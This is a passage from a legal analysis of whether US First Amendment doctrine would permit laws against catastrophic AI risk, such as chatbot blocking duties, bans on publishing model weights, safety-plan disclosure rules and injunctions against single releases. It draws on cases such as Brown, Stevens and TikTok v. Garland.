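Barthold objects that a government with this freedom could control what models say about politics. He compares such a model to the Soviet library in Arthur Koestler's novel *Darkness at Noon*, where new histories replace the old ones, except that someone can rewrite a model quickly and silently. Salib's theory would still protect users' interest in hearing what a model says, and a judge could use that to strike down the worst political rules. Even so, it would be risky to give up strict scrutiny for every chatbot answer to regulate the few that could help somebody make a weapon.

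Courts will probably agree that *Brandenburg* does not cover technical answers, but they are less likely to hold that AI outputs in general lack full protection. In *Brown*, Scalia wrote that the basic principles of free speech "do not vary" when a new medium appears, and the free speech group FIRE (2024) has quoted that line to argue against special rules for AI.

### A narrow exception for mass casualties

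Judges could instead accept that an AI's answer is speech but add an exception for speech that could help someone kill tens of thousands of people, as Volokh proposed in 2005. They would consider the gravity of the harm once, when they defined the exception, and would not have to estimate the chance of an attack in each case.

The main obstacle is the Supreme Court's refusal to create new exceptions to the First Amendment by weighing costs against benefits. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), the government defended a ban on depictions of animal cruelty by arguing that Congress may remove protection from a category of speech if its social costs outweigh its value. The Court called that idea "startling and dangerous". Scalia relied on *Stevens* a year later in *Brown*, reasoning that the American people had already compared the costs and benefits when they adopted the First Amendment, and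 that a legislature may not redo the comparison. Hand's method therefore cannot be used to create new exceptions, however large the harm.

However, the U.S. Supreme Court left room for long-standing exceptions that no court has yet identified. The government could point to the exception in *Near* for the sailing dates of troop ships, and to the Atomic Energy Act's secrecy rules for nuclear weapons. Both suggest that Americans have long accepted some limits on publishing information that could get many people killed.

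There may be too little history of banning weapons instructions to support a First Amendment exception for them. States had long punished cruelty to animals, but in *Stevens* the Court did not treat that as a tradition of banning depictions of it. Likewise, old laws against making weapons do not show that the government has always been able to ban instructions for making them.

Prosecutors have also made little use of the Atomic Energy Act against people who disclose secrets. Mark and Scher cite Ben-Ami Kadish, who was arrested in 2008 for sharing about 150 documents as an agent for Israel. Some contained restricted nuclear data, yet prosecutors charged him with espionage instead. His case is weak evidence of how the law would treat an outsider who works out a secret from public sources, as Howard Morland did for *The Progressive*, or a company whose model does so.

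A court might recognise an exception for detailed instructions for biological or nuclear weapons, but probably would not go much further. Such an exception might cover most of what a blocking duty forbids. It would be a poor fit for a ban on publishing model weights, because the same weights that let a model explain a virus also let it translate a poem or correct a student's essay.

### Gravity as a compelling interest

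Without a new exception, a law that targets speech for its content has to pass strict scrutiny. The government might argue that preventing even an unlikely catastrophe is a compelling interest. To win, it would have to address the demand for proof in *Brown*.

California had prohibited shops from selling or renting violent video games to minors, with a fine of up to $1,000. The state admitted that it could not show a "direct causal link" between the games and harm to children, but argued that its legislature was entitled to predict one from competing psychological studies. The Court struck the law down by seven votes to two. Scalia, writing for five justices, replied that judges defer to legislatures in this way under intermediate scrutiny, but that under strict scrutiny the state must identify an "actual problem" and bears the risk of uncertainty, so "ambiguous proof will not suffice".

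The evidence was weak. One study found that children who had just played a violent game were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore". The psychologist whose research California mainly relied on admitted that violent games affected children about as much as violence on television did, and that researchers had found the same effects in children watching Bugs Bunny cartoons.

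A government defending an AI law could argue that in *Brown*, California had poor evidence of a small harm, and the Court did not say how likely a harm must be once the government has proved that the risk is real. The government can test part of the causal link directly, for example by having researchers give the same harmless laboratory tasks to novices with and without a chatbot. If the chatbot users succeeded far more often, the government would have good evidence that the chatbot's answers help people do this kind of work, even though few people would ever attempt an attack.

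Judges have sometimes accepted predictions under a strict standard, most notably in *Humanitarian Law Project*, the case about teaching terrorist groups. The D.C. Circuit (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington, did so again when it upheld a law that would ban the video app TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The judges assumed that strict scrutiny applied and found the law necessary to counter Chinese efforts to collect data and secretly manipulate content. The Supreme Court affirmed under a milder standard, so it did not decide whether the law would survive strict scrutiny.

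But the evidence for an AI catastrophe has much of the same uncertainty that Scalia held against California. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Chief Justice Roberts, agreed that California's law was too vague to stand but urged caution about new technology, which legislators might understand better than judges. Scalia answered that if Alito was not sure whether games differed from older media, the state had not met its burden. Calvert, Bunker and Bissell suggest that the majority may have set the standard for social science evidence too high. They contrast the majority with Justice Stephen Breyer, who dissented and was willing to accept California's studies.

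A footnote in *Brown* could be another obstacle to such restrictions. Breyer had noted that about 20% of those under 17 could still buy games rated for older players despite the industry's voluntary rules. Scalia replied that the government "does not have a compelling interest in each marginal percentage point" of progress towards its goals. The law in the previous section's example lowered the chance of extinction from 0.1% to 0.099%. That is a thousandth of a percentage point, but it averts 80,000 expected deaths. Scalia was writing about game sales to minors, and a judge could fairly refuse to apply his remark to human survival. But courts that took it literally would ignore small reductions in risk even when the expected harm is enormous.

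The government would also have to explain why it restricted chatbots and not other sources of the same information. Courts struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors partly because the state didn't restrict violent cartoons. If a library book contains the same instructions as a chatbot's answer, blocking the answer achieves little. The government would need to show that a chatbot provides help the book can't, perhaps by answering follow-up questions or finding the mistake that ruined a novice's experiment.

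A blocking duty has a reasonable chance of passing strict scrutiny if the government can produce this evidence. Mark and Scher also think that biological weapons are a better basis for a restriction than the loss of human control over AI, which some courts may find too abstract. They note that a narrow law need not be perfect, and suggest that lawmakers borrow from the lists of dangerous capabilities companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic already use.

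A ban on publishing model weights would probably fail, because a judge would look for a less restrictive way to reduce the same danger. For instance, the government might let developers publish a model if they first removed the most dangerous material from its training data. If this worked nearly as well, the ban would not be the least restrictive means, even if everyone agreed that the catastrophe was possible.

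### Deferring to the government's prediction

The government can justify restricting speech much more easily if a court applies intermediate scrutiny, as the U.S. Supreme Court did in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). The law in that case gave TikTok's owner, ByteDance, 270 days to sell the app, which more than 170 million Americans used. The government did not dispute that a sale in that time was commercially impossible, so the law amounted to a ban. The Court upheld it, and no justice dissented.

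The Court treated the law as content-neutral because Congress wanted to stop China from collecting users' personal data, whatever those users posted, and because TikTok could not escape the law by changing what it showed people. It therefore applied intermediate scrutiny.

TikTok's lawyers did not seriously dispute what data the app collected or what China could do with it. They argued that China was "unlikely" to demand the data, since it had better ways of gathering intelligence. The Court replied that it had to give "substantial deference to the predictive judgments of Congress". Congress could act on a reasonable inference, based on substantial evidence, that China might use TikTok in this way, even if it never had. TikTok also proposed alternatives such as disclosure rules and limits on data sharing. The Court did not have to decide whether these would work, because a law can pass intermediate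 scrutiny even when a less restrictive one would be adequate.

This standard sets no minimum probability of harm, but the Court did not apply Hand's formula either, since it never compared the total burden on TikTok's users with the harm discounted by its probability. Without that comparison, the gravity of a harm helps make the government's interest important and may make judges more willing to defer, but a worse disaster gets no extra weight once the interest is important enough.

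Preventing an AI catastrophe would easily count as an important government interest, since courts have accepted highway safety and energy conservation, as Mark and Scher note. Probability would matter mainly when a judge considered whether the fear was a reasonable inference from the evidence. A 0.1% chance could meet that requirement if good tests supported the estimate.

Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, acknowledged that assessing what a foreign adversary may do requires "large elements of prophecy". He took the phrase from a 1948 opinion by Justice Jackson, who had the same doubts about prediction in *Dennis* but still voted to uphold the convictions. Gorsuch also voted to uphold the TikTok law, but he thought the government had built a convincing record over years of study.

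The Court warned against reading its TikTok decision broadly. It decided the case only a week after hearing it, and wrote that a law against any other speaker would need a separate inquiry. Chinese law can force TikTok's owner, ByteDance, to help with intelligence work, while an American AI developer has no such owner. Barthold thinks the Court decided wrongly and ignored its own advice not to "embarrass the future".

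A weights ban might also fail to qualify as content-neutral. A developer might avoid the ban by removing virology from its training data, whereas TikTok could not avoid the law by changing its videos. The government would answer that its tests measure a model's capabilities rather than its speech. This answer is more convincing for tests of whether a model can break into computers than for tests of how much it knows about viruses, since a model shows that knowledge by writing about them.

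Legislators' motives could matter too. The government had also defended the TikTok law as a way to stop China from secretly changing what users saw. The Court avoided deciding whether that reason depended on content, because it concluded that Congress would have passed the law for data protection alone. Gorsuch was glad that the Court had not endorsed the government's manipulation argument, writing that one person's "covert content manipulation" may be another's "editorial discretion". If legislators supported a weights ban partly because they disliked the models' politics, a judge would have to decide whether they would have passed it without that motive.

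Despite these difficulties, intermediate scrutiny is the most promising way to defend a weights ban. A court that sees weights mainly as instructions to a machine would probably apply it, and would then probably accept a well-supported prediction of disaster.

### Stopping a single release

A government without a suitable law might ask a judge to stop a company from publishing a particular model. Suppose a developer plans to release a model's weights next week, and government testers find that it can guide a novice through most of the steps of making a dangerous virus. The judge would apply the test from *Nebraska Press*, the murder case in which the Supreme Court used Hand's words.

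The judge in such a case would have test results for a particular model instead of a general theory about AI. Judge Warren argued about *The Progressive*'s article that a court can undo a mistaken ban but not a mistaken publication, and his point also applies to model weights.

The government would still have to prove the danger with the high degree of certainty that Chief Justice Burger required. Suppose the release has a 2% chance of leading to an attack that kills 100,000 people, which is an expected harm of 2,000 deaths. If a ban would remove the danger and its burden is as bad as 1,000 deaths, Hand's formula allows the ban, but Burger's test does not because a 2% chance is far from certain. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that there had so far been no demonstration of AI's destructive power.

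Secrecy would make the government's case harder to prove. The government might not want to describe its tests in open court, since a full account of what the model got right could help someone make the virus. In the TikTok case, the government gave the justices classified evidence that TikTok's lawyers could not see, and the Court based its decision only on the public record. Gorsuch approved of that choice and wrote that secret evidence raises "obvious constitutional concerns". Judges might let lawyers with security clearances examine the test results, but they would be wary of banning a publication on evidence that the publisher could not challenge.

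The order would also have to be effective, and stopping this release would prevent little harm if another company had already published a similar model or someone had leaked the weights. A judge is therefore unlikely to grant a permanent ban. A delay of a few weeks for independent testing is more plausible, though courts treat even a short ban on publication as a serious matter.

### The same danger under the three laws

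Suppose someone uses an AI model to help cause a pandemic. A judge who applied Hand's formula to any of the three laws would need to know how likely the pandemic was and how much the law reduced that likelihood. Under current doctrine, much depends on the kind of law.

The legality of a ban on releasing model weights depends mainly on whether the judge thinks it regulates the model's capabilities or the content of its output. If it regulates capabilities, it faces intermediate scrutiny at most. If it regulates content, it must survive strict scrutiny, and an exception for weapons instructions would help the government little. *Brandenburg* is no obstacle in either case, because releasing weights doesn't involve urging anyone to commit a crime. A court order might delay a single release, but it could not replace a general law.

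A blocking duty restricts much less speech than a weights ban, but it targets speech by subject, so strict scrutiny is hard to avoid. Mark and Scher think blocking instructions for biological weapons is closer to banning conduct than to banning speech, but they still advise lawmakers to prepare for strict scrutiny. To defend the duty, the government would need a mass-casualty exception, strong evidence that the answers help someone build a weapon, or a ruling that chatbot answers are not protected speech. Precedents on stopping a single publication help little here, because a chatbot keeps writing new answers that nobody can list in advance.

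Requiring an AI company to publish a safety plan compels speech rather than suppressing it, so the legal question is whether the government may compel that statement. *Brandenburg*, a mass-casualty exception and the law on publication bans are irrelevant because they concern suppression. The argument that a model is not a speaker is also irrelevant, because the company itself publishes the plan. In xAI's case, a federal judge thought the required data summaries were probably only commercial speech, which gets less protection. A safety plan could get similar treatment if it lists the company's tests and precautions, but probably not if it must include a disputed figure such as the chance of extinction.

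The table gives a rough forecast of how courts would rule at three probabilities of the pandemic, assuming the government has good evidence for its estimate. The weights ban has two rows because the ruling depends heavily on how a judge classifies the ban.

| Restriction or duty | 10% chance | 0.1% chance | One in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning duty | Probably upheld | Probably upheld | Probably upheld |
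| Weights ban, treated as a rule about capability | Probably upheld | Probably upheld | Doubtful |
| Blocking duty | Depends on proof that answers help | Depends on proof that answers help | Probably struck down |
| Weights ban, treated as a rule about content | Doubtful | Probably struck down | Probably struck down |
| Permanent order against one release | Probably refused | Probably refused | Probably refused |

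These are guesses about cases that no court has decided, and a judge who believed in a 10% chance of a pandemic might stretch any of these rules. But raising the probability a hundredfold, from 0.1% to 10%, changes only one row of the table, from a probable loss to a doubtful case. Reclassifying the weights ban as a rule about capability turns a probable loss into a probable win even if the probability stays at 0.1%.

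*Brown* and the TikTok case differ just as sharply. California could not impose a $1,000 fine for selling a violent game to a child, even though a parent could still buy the child the game, yet Congress could effectively close an app with 170 million American users because of something China might do. National security explains part of the difference, but the Court also reviewed California's law under a stricter standard because it singled out a kind of content, which the TikTok law did not.

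This gives legislators a bad incentive. A blocking duty would stop a few dangerous answers and leave the rest of a model available to everyone. A weights ban would also keep the model from researchers who want to study it and people who want to run it privately for harmless purposes. Yet courts might apply the milder test to the ban, so a legislature worried about one kind of weapon could find a restriction on whole models easier to defend than a restriction on the instructions it fears.
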